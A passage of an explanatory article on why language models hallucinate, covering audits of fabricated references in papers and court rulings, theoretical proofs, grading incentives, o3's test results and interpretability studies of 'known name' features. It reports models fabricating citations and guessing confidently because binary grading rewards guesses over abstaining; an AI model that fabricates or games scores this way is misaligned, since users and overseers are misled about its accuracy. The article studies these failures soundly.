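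By August 2025 the increase was 1.91% of references on SSRN, 0.39% on arXiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 0.21% on bioRxiv. Assuming the trend continued to the end of the year, the researchers estimated 146,932 hallucinated references in these four collections for 2025. Many papers had a few each, which suggests that authors accepted some of a chatbot's suggestions without looking them up. Fields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more unmatched references.

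Existing checks stopped few hallucinated references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of those submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. When bioRxiv papers containing such references later appeared in journals, 85% of the references were still in the published version.

A second audit, by Maxim Topaz and colleagues in *The Lancet*, covered 2.47 million papers in PubMed Central. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one in 2,828 papers contained at least one fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. In one of the papers, 18 of 30 references were false. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected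 papers at the time of the audit.

Both audits found that the problem is growing, but their estimates of its size differ. Topaz's team found about 51 fabricated references per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025. With an average of 39 references checked per paper, that is roughly 0.013% of references, about a twentieth of what Zhao and colleagues estimated for the same archive that August.

Much of the gap probably comes from the references that Topaz's team left out. HealthDay's *Audit Study Reveals Fabricated References Used in Number of Medical Papers* (2026) reports that the team checked only references with a PubMed identification number, which excluded 23%. An invented paper has no such number, so many fabrications may be among the excluded references. Practical Neurology also points out that the team estimated how many of the references it flagged were truly false, but not how many false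 ones it missed. The team's figure is therefore best read as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues' estimate could be too high if something other than AI also made references harder to match after 2022.

These two audits are stronger evidence that the problem is growing than the court count is, because each team applied one method to old and new papers alike, so better detection can't explain the rise. Neither audit proves that a chatbot wrote any particular reference, and Topaz's team mentions other possible causes, including paper mills, which are businesses that sell fake research. But the rise was sharp, followed the spread of chatbots, and occurred in the fields that use them most, so it is hard to explain without them.

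The rise could have happened without the models becoming worse, because both audits measure false references as a share of published work, and that share increases when more authors use AI. According to The Decoder, papers are also usually published 100 to 200 days after submission, so those from early 2026 mostly reflect the models of 2025.

The share is far higher among references that a model writes. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (2025), researchers had GPT-4o write reviews of mental health research and found that 35 of its 176 references, or 20%, were fabricated. The share was 6% for major depression but 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder, which have less research for a model to learn from. Many of the fabricated references included a DOI, a permanent link that identifies a published article. About two-thirds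 of those links worked but led to an unrelated paper, so an author who checked only that the link opened would have missed the error.

### Errors in official documents

False material has also appeared in official documents. In 2025 a federal court in Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law that restricts teaching about diversity in public schools. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) lists the errors in the court's order, which cited a nonexistent appeal decision, named the wrong parties, quoted passages that are not in the law, and relied on statements from people who don't exist. The judge explained that a law clerk had used a generative AI tool and that the draft should never have been issued, but described the errors as clerical. On 22 October 2026 an appeals court rejected that explanation, cancelled a later order and assigned the case to a different judge.

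A state judge in Oklahoma has separately admitted that a ruling researched with ChatGPT included two fictitious cases. These individual incidents don't show how many official documents contain similar errors. The Mississippi order came under suspicion in a contested lawsuit, where lawyers on both sides had a reason to read every line, and few government reports are read that closely.

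## Why does learning from text produce false statements?

Some of a chatbot's false statements repeat falsehoods in its training text. But Kalai and colleagues proved in 2025 that a base model will make errors even if all the text it learns from is true.

A model can trivially avoid errors by always replying "I don't know" or by only reciting error-free training text. But such a model fails at the task of pretraining, which is to match the probabilities of a whole body of language, including true sentences that the training sample leaves out. A model that matched those probabilities perfectly would also make no errors, but it would need far more text than anyone could collect. The proof concerns ordinary base models, which fit the text well but not perfectly.

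### Writing and judging

The proof compares writing a statement with judging one. Any language model can act as a judge, because it gives every statement a probability. If the probability is above a certain threshold, we count the statement as valid, and otherwise as false. To test this classifier, we give it an even mix of true statements from the same source as the training text and plausible false ones picked at random. The following inequality links the two kinds of error:

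err ≥ 2 × err_class − |V| ÷ |E| − δ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| err | The probability that a statement the model writes is false |
| err_class | The share of the test statements that the classifier gets wrong |
| \|V\| | The number of valid statements |
| \|E\| | The number of plausible false statements; the threshold is 1 ÷ \|E\| |
| δ | The calibration term: how far the model's total probability for statements above the threshold differs from their true share of the source text |

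The factor of 2 comes from false statements that the classifier wrongly accepts because their probability is above the threshold. The |E| false statements make up half the test in equal shares, so wrongly accepting one adds 1 ÷ (2|E|) to the classification error. The model writes that statement with a probability of more than 1 ÷ |E|, so the statement adds more than twice as much to the model's own error rate.

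The classifier can also wrongly reject true statements that lie below the threshold. If these make up 30% of real text, they make up 15% of the test. A calibrated model also writes below-threshold statements about 30% of the time. Few of those can be true, because there are only |V| true statements and each has a probability of at most 1 ÷ |E|. The rest are false, so the model's error rate is at least 30% − |V| ÷ |E| − δ, where δ allows for miscalibration.

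For example, suppose someone's birthday is not in the training text and the model must give a date. There is one right date and 364 wrong ones. A calibrated model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. It misclassifies only the true examples, which make up half the test, so err_class is 0.5. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The inequality gives a minimum error of 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

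The inequality is much less useful when there are few ways to be wrong. A true-or-false question has one right answer and one wrong one, so |V| ÷ |E| is 1 and the minimum error the inequality guarantees drops to zero. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions.

### Why the calibration term is small

Pretraining reduces the loss, which is high when the model gives low probabilities to the text that actually occurs. Suppose statements above the threshold make up 50% of real text but the model writes them 60% of the time, so δ is 0.1. Shrinking the probabilities of all these statements by one common factor, and raising the others to compensate, would reduce the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the loss as that factor changes. If training continues until small adjustments no longer help, the slope is close to zero and so is δ. This assumes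 the model is flexible enough to make such an adjustment, which is a modest requirement for a large network.

A model that gave every possible statement the same probability would also have a δ of zero. But the model that always says "I don't know" has a δ close to 1 if that reply is rare in the source text, so it avoids errors without violating the inequality. Post-training can also move a model away from calibration, so the proof applies only to base models and doesn't settle whether later training can remove the errors.

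### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues do not expect the same unavoidable errors in grammar, because a model can learn grammar from patterns that recur throughout its training text. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so the model can only guess a person's birthday unless the text includes it.

To estimate how often this will happen, the researchers use a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a collector catches 1,000 butterflies, and 50 of them belong to species caught only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next butterfly will be a new species is 50 ÷ 1,000, or 5%. The reasoning is that a butterfly picked at random from the 1,000 has a 5% chance of being one of those 50, the only ones whose species is missing from the other 999.

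The equivalent for a language model is the singleton rate, the share of training examples that answer a question no other example answers. Einstein's birthday appears many times, while a less famous person's may appear only once, in an obituary. If the singleton rate is 20%, about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source will be about people whose birthdays are not in the training data. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala connected this estimate to hallucination in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The 2025 paper extends the result to models that answer questions and can abstain.

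The proof relies on the fact that nothing in the training data bears on an unseen birthday. We can therefore imagine that someone draws the date from a hat after training has finished, and no training method can prepare a model for that draw. With a singleton rate sr and N training examples, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2 ÷ |E| − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

Here |E| is the number of wrong answers to each question, or the smallest such number if it varies. The 2 is there because each question has two valid replies, the right answer and "I don't know". The next term allows for chance in which examples end up in the training data. For a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates per person and a billion examples, the calculation is:

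err ≥ 0.20 − 2/364 − (35 + 6 × 20.72)/31,623 − δ

err ≥ 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0050 − δ ≈ 0.189 − δ

The error is therefore at least about 19%, less the calibration term. If δ were 0.02, the minimum would be about 17%. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method that comes close to the minimum, with an error of at most about 20.0% for the same figures. It memorises every birthday in the training data and guesses evenly among the dates for everyone else, abstaining as often as the source text does. The guaranteed minimum is much lower for smaller collections, falling to about 7.7% with a million examples, although the actual error could still be close to 20%.

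The 20% is a hypothetical figure, and it is a share of examples, not of people. Suppose a billion birthday statements include 200 million people who appear once each and 10 million famous people who account for the rest. About 95% of the people then appear only once, but the singleton rate is still 20%. The error rate applies when users ask about people in the same proportions as they appear in the text. Someone who mostly asks about obscure people will get more wrong answers.

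The same pattern appears in citations. GPT-4o fabricated references more often when writing about less-studied mental disorders, which fits the theory. This doesn't test the formula, though, because nobody counted how often each paper appeared in the model's training text.

### Unsuitable models, unfamiliar questions and false text

A model can also fail when there is a pattern to learn. Trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from only the two before it. To finish "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of", which would be the same if the sentence began with "He". It therefore has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". If both sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it learns from.

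Letter counting is a modern example. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK, while DeepSeek-R1 counted them correctly. Kalai and colleagues assume the two models had similar training data, so they attribute V3's error to how it handles the task and not to missing information. The ability to work through the letters might have helped V3 more than additional text about spelling.

Some questions are very unlike the training text. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this may be why some models get "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" wrong. Other questions take too much computation to answer. If a user asks for the contents of a securely encrypted message, the model can't work them out in any reasonable time, even if its training text fully explains the encryption method, so the only valid response it can practically give is to decline to answer.

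Finally, the training text itself contains falsehoods. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting these just as it does for predicting facts, and repetition makes them easier to learn. A model may therefore reproduce a popular myth more reliably than a true detail that appears once. Kalai and colleagues expect these inherited errors to add to the minimum error rate they calculated for error-free data, but give no formula for them. Post-training reduces some of these errors, including common misconceptions.

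### When memory is limited

The singleton rate explains errors about facts that a model has not seen. But a model can also get facts from its training text wrong, because it can't store everything. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, studied this problem by removing the uncertainty about unseen facts. In their setting, every statement outside a limited set of facts from training counts as false. The model gives each statement a confidence score between 0 and 1, and it could avoid all errors if it stored exactly which statements were in the set.

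Their main result is a rate-distortion theorem, which gives the least memory a model needs for a given level of error. It applies when the facts have no pattern and are very rare among all plausible statements. The minimum memory per fact, in bits, is then the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the scores of true and false statements. The model needs more memory to keep these two sets of scores far apart.

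Guo and Li then worked out the best use of a fixed amount of memory when the penalty for errors is the logarithmic loss common in training. One might expect a model that is short of memory to forget some facts or give them middling scores. Instead, the best solution gives every fact the same high score and most false statements a score of zero. The remaining false statements, a fraction q of the total, get exactly the same high score as the facts. The memory needed per fact, b, is:

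b = log₂(1 ÷ q), so q = 2⁻ᵇ

Each extra bit per fact halves the number of false statements that pass as true. For example, suppose a model has to recognise 10,000 valid identification numbers among the 10 trillion possible 13-digit numbers. With 20 bits for each valid number, the share of invalid numbers that pass as valid (q) is a little under one in a million, so about 9.5 million invalid numbers would score as highly as the valid ones.

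Learning from text produces false statements for a reason similar to why a doorman would let in strangers if he had room to write down only the guests' initials. He would admit every guest, but also any stranger whose initials matched. Bloom filters, a type of compact data structure, use the same idea. They recognise every stored item but also accept some others by mistake.

Unlike the argument about singletons, the theorem gives a reason for errors even when the model has seen every fact and is free to reject everything else. It also explains why an error can look as certain as a fact. When a calibrated model guesses an unseen birthday, it gives every date a low probability, so someone who could read those probabilities would recognise the guess. In Guo and Li's solution, the false statement has the same score as the facts, so any cut-off that removes it also removes all the facts. DeepSeek-V3's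 three different answers about Kalai's birthday look more like guesses about a missing fact, while the same wrong date every time could be a failure of memory.

Guo and Li tested the prediction by training small networks to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. As predicted, some false strings scored as high as the true ones. For a network with one parameter per string, the scores were about 12% less memory-efficient than the theoretical optimum. They then fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model, Qwen3.5-2B, on random identification numbers and real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. Those results were 14% to 22% above the minimum. Knowledge from pretraining made learning faster but didn't noticeably improve the final trade-off.

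These experiments test whether a model can recognise a fact, not whether it can write a paragraph about it. It is also unclear how much memory a large chatbot has for such facts. Guo and Li argue that it may be much less than the number of parameters suggests, because language and reasoning also use those parameters and matter more to the training loss. Their small networks stored about 2 bits per parameter, but the fine-tuned model stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trainable parameter. If memory is the problem, retrieval should help, since the model no longer has to store the facts in its weights.

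### How realistic are the assumptions?

The formula for singletons assumes that each question has one correct answer and one way to write it. A birthday in a fixed format fits this assumption well. Most facts can be worded in many ways, and Kalai and colleagues expect that to produce more errors. But a question with many acceptable answers is also easier to get right by luck, and the formula doesn't cover that case.

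The theory also treats all errors as equal. A biography with one wrong date counts the same as an invented life story. The theory can therefore give a minimum for how many biographies contain a mistake, but not for how bad the mistakes are. It also can't represent a hedged answer such as "sometime in autumn", or a reply that is wrong only because the user meant something else.

The assumption that facts have no pattern matters more. In Kalai and Vempala's original theory, every statement missing from the training text is equally likely to be true. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that this would make it almost impossible for a model to discover anything, because true statements are so rare that a new statement would almost always be false. In science, however, known results make some new ideas more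 plausible than others.

They therefore added a group of promising statements, each with a probability of being true between α and β. The ratio of discoveries to hallucinations in this group must lie between α ÷ (1 − α) and β ÷ (1 − β). If every statement in the group has an even chance of being true, the model makes one discovery for each hallucination. The researchers then trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and compared the proposals with results from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Models whose training data contained more facts that appeared only once made more discoveries. The singleton rate is therefore a good guide to how often a model has to go beyond its training data, but how often it is then wrong depends on the subject. It will nearly always be wrong about birthdays, but may be right much more often about chemistry.

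Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, dropped a different assumption, that the model is calibrated. They showed that even a badly calibrated model will, with high probability, hallucinate if it writes statements from outside its training text. Adding more training data does not remove the problem as long as the model keeps writing such statements. They still assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, so their result is also less convincing for subjects with strong patterns.

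In their account, this mathematics uses a narrow definition of truth, in which a statement is a fact if it can occur in the source of the training text. For a model trained on Wikipedia, every statement in Wikipedia is therefore a fact, including the mistakes, and repeating one of those mistakes does not count as an error.

### Experiments with controlled training data

It is hard to change how often each fact appears in a commercial chatbot's training text, so Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, used small models and data they could control. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from only the one before it, on lists of film facts such as the actor, title, director and year. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

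Errors increased with the singleton rate, as the theory predicts, but only half as steeply as they would for a perfectly calibrated model. Miscalibration also increased with the singleton rate, which lowers the minimum error rate that the theory guarantees. Because the inequality is a theorem, the experiment could not have disproved it, but it does show that the singleton rate has a large effect on errors in models that are far from ideal.

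Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four older language models on 10,000 synthetic biographies. Again, the models hallucinated less when fewer biographies appeared only once. They also deliberately made some models overconfident by repeating a small part of the training data. In T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucinations by about 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, although normal training would have continued to improve it slightly.

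This supports the claim that calibration and hallucination are connected, but it does not yet provide a practical remedy. In two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots, late repetition increased hallucinations, and early repetition reduced them by only 8% to 10%. A model may also bring up the repeated facts where they don't belong. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the study for the journal that published it, so the study is not a fully independent check of their theory.

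## Why do models guess instead of saying they do not know?

Pretraining makes some errors unavoidable in a base model, but post-training can teach the model to abstain, so a finished chatbot need not make them. Kalai and colleagues think many of these errors persist because of how developers grade models. Most tests use binary grading, which gives one point for a correct answer and none for an error or an abstention, so guessing always gives the best expected score.

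If a model has no information about someone's birthday, a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. On a test that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess earns about 0.003 points on average. Over 1,000 such questions, a model that always guessed would gain about three points and make about 997 false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that, in general, some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining. One of the plausible answers must be correct, so at least one has a probability above zero. Web search doesn't change this, because guessing still has the higher expected score whenever the search finds nothing useful.

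Kalai and colleagues (2026) measured how guessing affects GPT-5-mini's scores. They gave the model the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA twice, the second time with a note that only correct answers would earn credit.

| GPT-5-mini | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Told that only correct answers count | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

The note raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 5.8 percentage points and its error rate by 55.9 points. Only about 9% of the extra answers were right, so most of the original abstentions were sensible. Those abstentions still put it behind the older o4-mini, which rarely abstains and got 20.6% right without the note. With the note, GPT-5-mini led by 21.8% to 20.2%, so o4-mini's earlier lead came from guessing more often rather than from greater knowledge.

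### How common is binary grading?

In a 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues examined ten well-known tests from four popular public rankings of models and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong. Some of the nine are multiple-choice exams with no "I don't know" option. In another, SWE-bench, models try to fix real software problems and are graded on whether the repaired program passes a set of tests. A model that submits a broken repair gets the same score, zero, as one that admits it couldn't find a repair.

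Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, also uses binary grading, but it separately reports calibration, which is how well each model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Calibration doesn't reliably detect hallucinations, because a model that got every question wrong and always stated 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated.

Several of these tests use language models to grade the answers. These graders sometimes accept long answers that are wrong, so a wrong guess can get a full point.

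Ten tests are a small sample, and the survey dates from mid-2025. One of the four leaderboards is part of a collection of hundreds of tests, a few of which accept "I don't know" as a correct answer. The overall ranking from Artificial Analysis now gives some weight to a low hallucination rate, but twice as much to accuracy.

Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding more hallucination tests would be enough to stop models from guessing. They contrast guessing with a chatbot's habit of opening its replies with "Certainly". A developer can remove that habit with one special test, because dropping the word barely affects the model's other scores. But guessing less lowers a model's score on every test with binary grading.

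### Confidence targets

Some exams discourage guessing by deducting marks for wrong answers, as the American SAT used to do. Kalai and colleagues propose scoring language models the same way and stating the rule in each question. The rule includes a confidence target, t, and the model should abstain if its probability of being right is below t. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and an error loses t ÷ (1 − t) points.

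This penalty makes t the break-even point. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is:

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile if this is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, or p − pt > t − pt, which simplifies to p > t.

Suppose a model is 60% confident in an answer and the target is 0.75. The penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3, so the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and the model should abstain. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2.) With other targets, the same 60% confidence gives these results:

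| Target (t) | Penalty for an error | Expected score | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

A target of 0 is binary grading, and a target of 0.5 gives the net score used in AA-Omniscience.

Tests with penalties are an old idea, but most don't state how large the penalty is. The right size depends on the situation, since a wrong expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. If the penalty is hidden, a model that often abstains will outscore one that usually guesses when the penalty is large, but not when it is small. If each question states how confident the model must be to answer, a single model can do best at every confidence level by abstaining whenever its chance of being right is below that level. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration.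 The model doesn't have to report its confidence as a number, which would lead to replies like "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th".

In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues tested whether stated rules would give developers a reason to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. In this method, a model answers each question twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table shows average scores on SimpleQA without and with this check.

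| | Accuracy, no rule stated | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check reduced errors in all four models, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it every time. With a stated penalty of 1, it improved every score. Scoring with a penalty that the models weren't told about also favoured the check, so the penalty itself accounts for much of the improvement. Stating the rule also helped when errors carried no penalty, because the models then knew that they should always answer and could use the second attempt to choose the better of two answers. This raised accuracy by one or two points.

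The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. Without the check, all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by abstaining from every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, although the instructions told it to answer only above that level. Stating a target therefore helps only as far as a model can tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

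### When people rate the answers

Developers also use human ratings in post-training. Typically, people compare two replies to the same question, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which one they will prefer. Reinforcement learning then makes highly rated replies more likely. Raters who don't notice a mistake can prefer the wrong answer to a reply that says "I don't know."

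Suppose a model's guesses are right 20% of the time and raters recognise half of the wrong ones. If raters prefer any answer that seems right to "I don't know", the guesses will win 60% of the comparisons, because they win the 20% where they are right and half of the other 80%. If raters caught every error, the guesses would win only 20%, and training would favour saying "I don't know". Ratings can similarly encourage models to agree with users, because a rater who shares a user's mistaken belief may mark down a reply that corrects it.

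*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that if reward models favour length and confidence over accuracy, training will shift a language model towards detailed fabrications.

A written marking guide can still reward guessing over admitting ignorance. WildBench, the only one of the ten tests without binary grading, has a language model score replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. The guide gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. A reply of "I don't know" would probably score 3 or 4.

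But human ratings can also reduce hallucinations, as Kalai and colleagues note for common misconceptions. Raters can recognise a well-known myth much more easily than a wrong date in the biography of someone they have never heard of.

### The case of o3

In April 2025 OpenAI released o3, a reasoning model that writes out its working before it answers. OpenAI's system card for the model, a report on its tests and known faults, showed that o3 hallucinated about twice as often as its predecessor o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions about people (OpenAI, 2025). The smaller o4-mini, released at the same time, did even worse.

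| PersonQA | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| Hallucination rate | 16% | 33% | 48% |

OpenAI expected o4-mini's result, because smaller models know less about the world. It explained o3's result by saying that the model made more claims overall, and so more correct and more false ones, but added that the cause needed more research.

The figures are consistent with o3 guessing more than o1. If both rates are shares of all the questions, as seems likely from the numbers, o1 left about 37% of them without a definite answer and o3 only about 8%. Per hundred questions, o3 gave 12 more right answers than o1 and 17 more wrong ones. Under binary grading, o3 leads by 59 to 47, but deducting a point for each wrong answer would put o1 ahead by 31 to 26.

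One test is weak evidence, however. The difference was smaller on SimpleQA, where the hallucination rates were 51% for o3 and 44% for o1. PersonQA is OpenAI's own test, and the programmer Simon Willison could find no published details of it. Willison (2025) found the increase interesting but doubted that it deserved dozens of headlines.

Later results show that reasoning models don't have to guess this much. GPT-5-mini, also a reasoning model, declined to answer 63% of the SimpleQA questions. GPT-6 Astra learned to reason through reinforcement learning, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was much lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, though Sol's high rate in 2026 shows that progress since o3 has not been steady.

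### Is grading really to blame?

Leaderboards rank finished models and don't train them. Kalai and colleagues concede in OpenAI's public summary that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". But in a talk about the work, co-author Santosh Vempala said that post-training itself penalises "I don't know" as badly as errors. This is true if a company's training reward is binary. A guess then sometimes earns a reward and an abstention never does, so training directly makes guesses more likely. The survey of ten tests can't show how often training does this, because it covered public benchmarks and not the rewards that companies use.

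The survey better supports an indirect effect. Developers use test scores to choose between training data, model designs and training methods, so they may choose a version that guesses more. Companies have a motive to raise their scores. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI published the highest scores GPT-6 Astra reached at any effort setting, and quotes two Stanford researchers who say that re-running tests under different conditions is good for marketing. However, re-running a test changes the published score but not the model, so this is evidence of the motive, but not that it made any model guess more.

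Developers could also penalise errors in their own training, however public tests score them. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. The company also released GPT-5-mini even though its frequent abstentions gave it lower accuracy than o4-mini on SimpleQA. Public tests therefore don't force a company to build a model that guesses, although they make a cautious model look less knowledgeable. Three of the 2025 paper's four authors worked at OpenAI when they wrote it, and their explanation shifts some of the responsibility from developers to the field's tests. That is a reason to read it carefully, but its arithmetic about binary grading is correct.

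Users may also dislike a chatbot that often declines to answer, which would give companies a commercial reason to prefer guessing. This is a good argument against requiring a model to be very confident before it answers, but a weak one for requiring no confidence at all, which suits only people who lose nothing by being misled. A model can also hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask what the user meant, but binary grading gives no credit for any of these. The harder problem is that users rarely say how sure they need a chatbot to be. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests without a stated confidence target are closer to everyday use in this respect. A model that followed every stated target perfectly could still misjudge how much caution a user wants.

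Some hallucinations occur even when the model has the relevant knowledge, so better grading might not prevent them. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions that fitted two similar scientists except for one decisive fact. In a simple version, a model has to decide whether a physicist who did not formulate special relativity is Einstein or Fermi. It may still choose Einstein because its training text so often links him with relativity. When the models had to reply with only a name, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37% across eight model configurations. Many of the errors came from models that answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately.

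Hu and colleagues found similar mistakes in 500 questions about everyday life, with error rates of 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek. An example of this type of problem is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. The researchers designed the questions as traps and made the models choose an answer, so the results don't show how often such errors occur in ordinary use or whether the models would have abstained if allowed to. But penalising errors discourages a model only from giving answers it rates as doubtful, and a strong false association can lead it to rate a wrong answer as likely to be correct.

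## What happens inside a model when it makes something up?

Training and grading help explain why models guess so often, but not what happens inside a model when it guesses. Researchers have traced part of that process in a few models and found internal signals that separate names a model has learned about from names it hasn't. By changing those signals, they have made models invent answers to questions the models would otherwise have declined.

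### How researchers test what a feature does

A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which its layers update one after another. Units called neurons compute much of each update, but they are hard to interpret individually because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Interpretability researchers therefore train a second network to represent the activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. They label a feature by reading the texts that activate it. Because a signal can predict a behaviour without causing it, they then test the label by turning the feature up or down while the model runs. For example, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) replaced the active Texas features with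 California ones, and the answer changed to "Sacramento".

### The circuit for known names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found features of this kind for familiar and unfamiliar names. They asked small open models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. In Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, one feature was active almost only for known names and another almost only for unknown ones. "Michael Jordan" activated the first, while the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated the second.

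Turning up the "unknown" feature made the chat version of the model abstain on almost all of 100 test questions. It even declined to say where the basketball star LeBron James was born. Turning up the "known" feature had a weaker effect overall, but it could make the model hallucinate. The model normally declined to give a birth date for Wilson Brown, a made-up player, but with the feature turned up it answered 1 August 1994.

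Ferrando and colleagues found both features with tools trained on the base model, yet the features affected whether the chat model declined to answer. This suggests that the model learned to distinguish known from unknown names during pretraining, and that post-training linked that distinction to declining to answer.

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku and traced more of the circuit around it. One name they tested was Michael Batkin, which the model doesn't recognise. When they gave it only the start of a sentence to complete, as one would with a base model, it wrote that Batkin plays pickleball. When they asked it as an assistant which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could find no definite record of such a person.

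Two groups of features have opposing effects on the assistant's reply. Features related to sport make it more likely to name a sport, while "can't answer" features make it more likely to apologize. The "can't answer" features are on by default because they receive input from features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them.

When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball". To test this explanation, Lindsey and colleagues turned up the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, and the model named an apparently random sport, such as chess. When they turned those features down in the Jordan question, the model sometimes gave replies like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

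The same circuit can also fail on its own. When the researchers asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". The paper is real and famous, but Karpathy didn't write it, so the answer was a hallucination but not a fabrication. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, the model declined to answer.

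None of the "known answer" features were active for Batson, and turning them up made the model hallucinate. Several were active for Karpathy, although more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers turned these down far enough, the model abstained. Recognising Karpathy's name was apparently enough to suppress the model's default of abstaining, even though it could not reliably name anything he had written.

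Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, calls this a misfire and says it can happen when the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. The Karpathy case is slightly different because the model also associated him with deep learning, which is probably why its answer was a famous deep-learning paper.

Some results did not fit the proposed circuit. Turning up the "unknown name" features should have made the model abstain on the Jordan question, but it didn't. Lindsey and colleagues also had to change features by much more than their normal activity to get interesting effects, and they conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Ferrando and colleagues used strong interventions too, adding a signal about twice the size of the activity already present. Changes that large can show that a feature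 is able to affect an answer, but they are weaker evidence of how much it contributes in normal use.

The Karpathy case is also a single example from a method that gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. It shows one way a hallucination can arise, but not how many arise that way.

### Neurons that predict hallucinations

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of hallucination in individual neurons. They asked six open models trivia questions, ten times each. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly without abstaining. They then fitted a statistical model that uses each neuron's contribution to an answer to predict whether the answer is false. Because the fitting method penalises every extra neuron, it kept fewer than 0.1% of them, and in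 some models only about one in 100,000.

The table shows how often these "H-Neurons" correctly classified new answers as true or false in three of the models. The figures in brackets are for the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Guessing would give about 50%.

| | Trivia questions | Questions about invented things |
|---|---|---|
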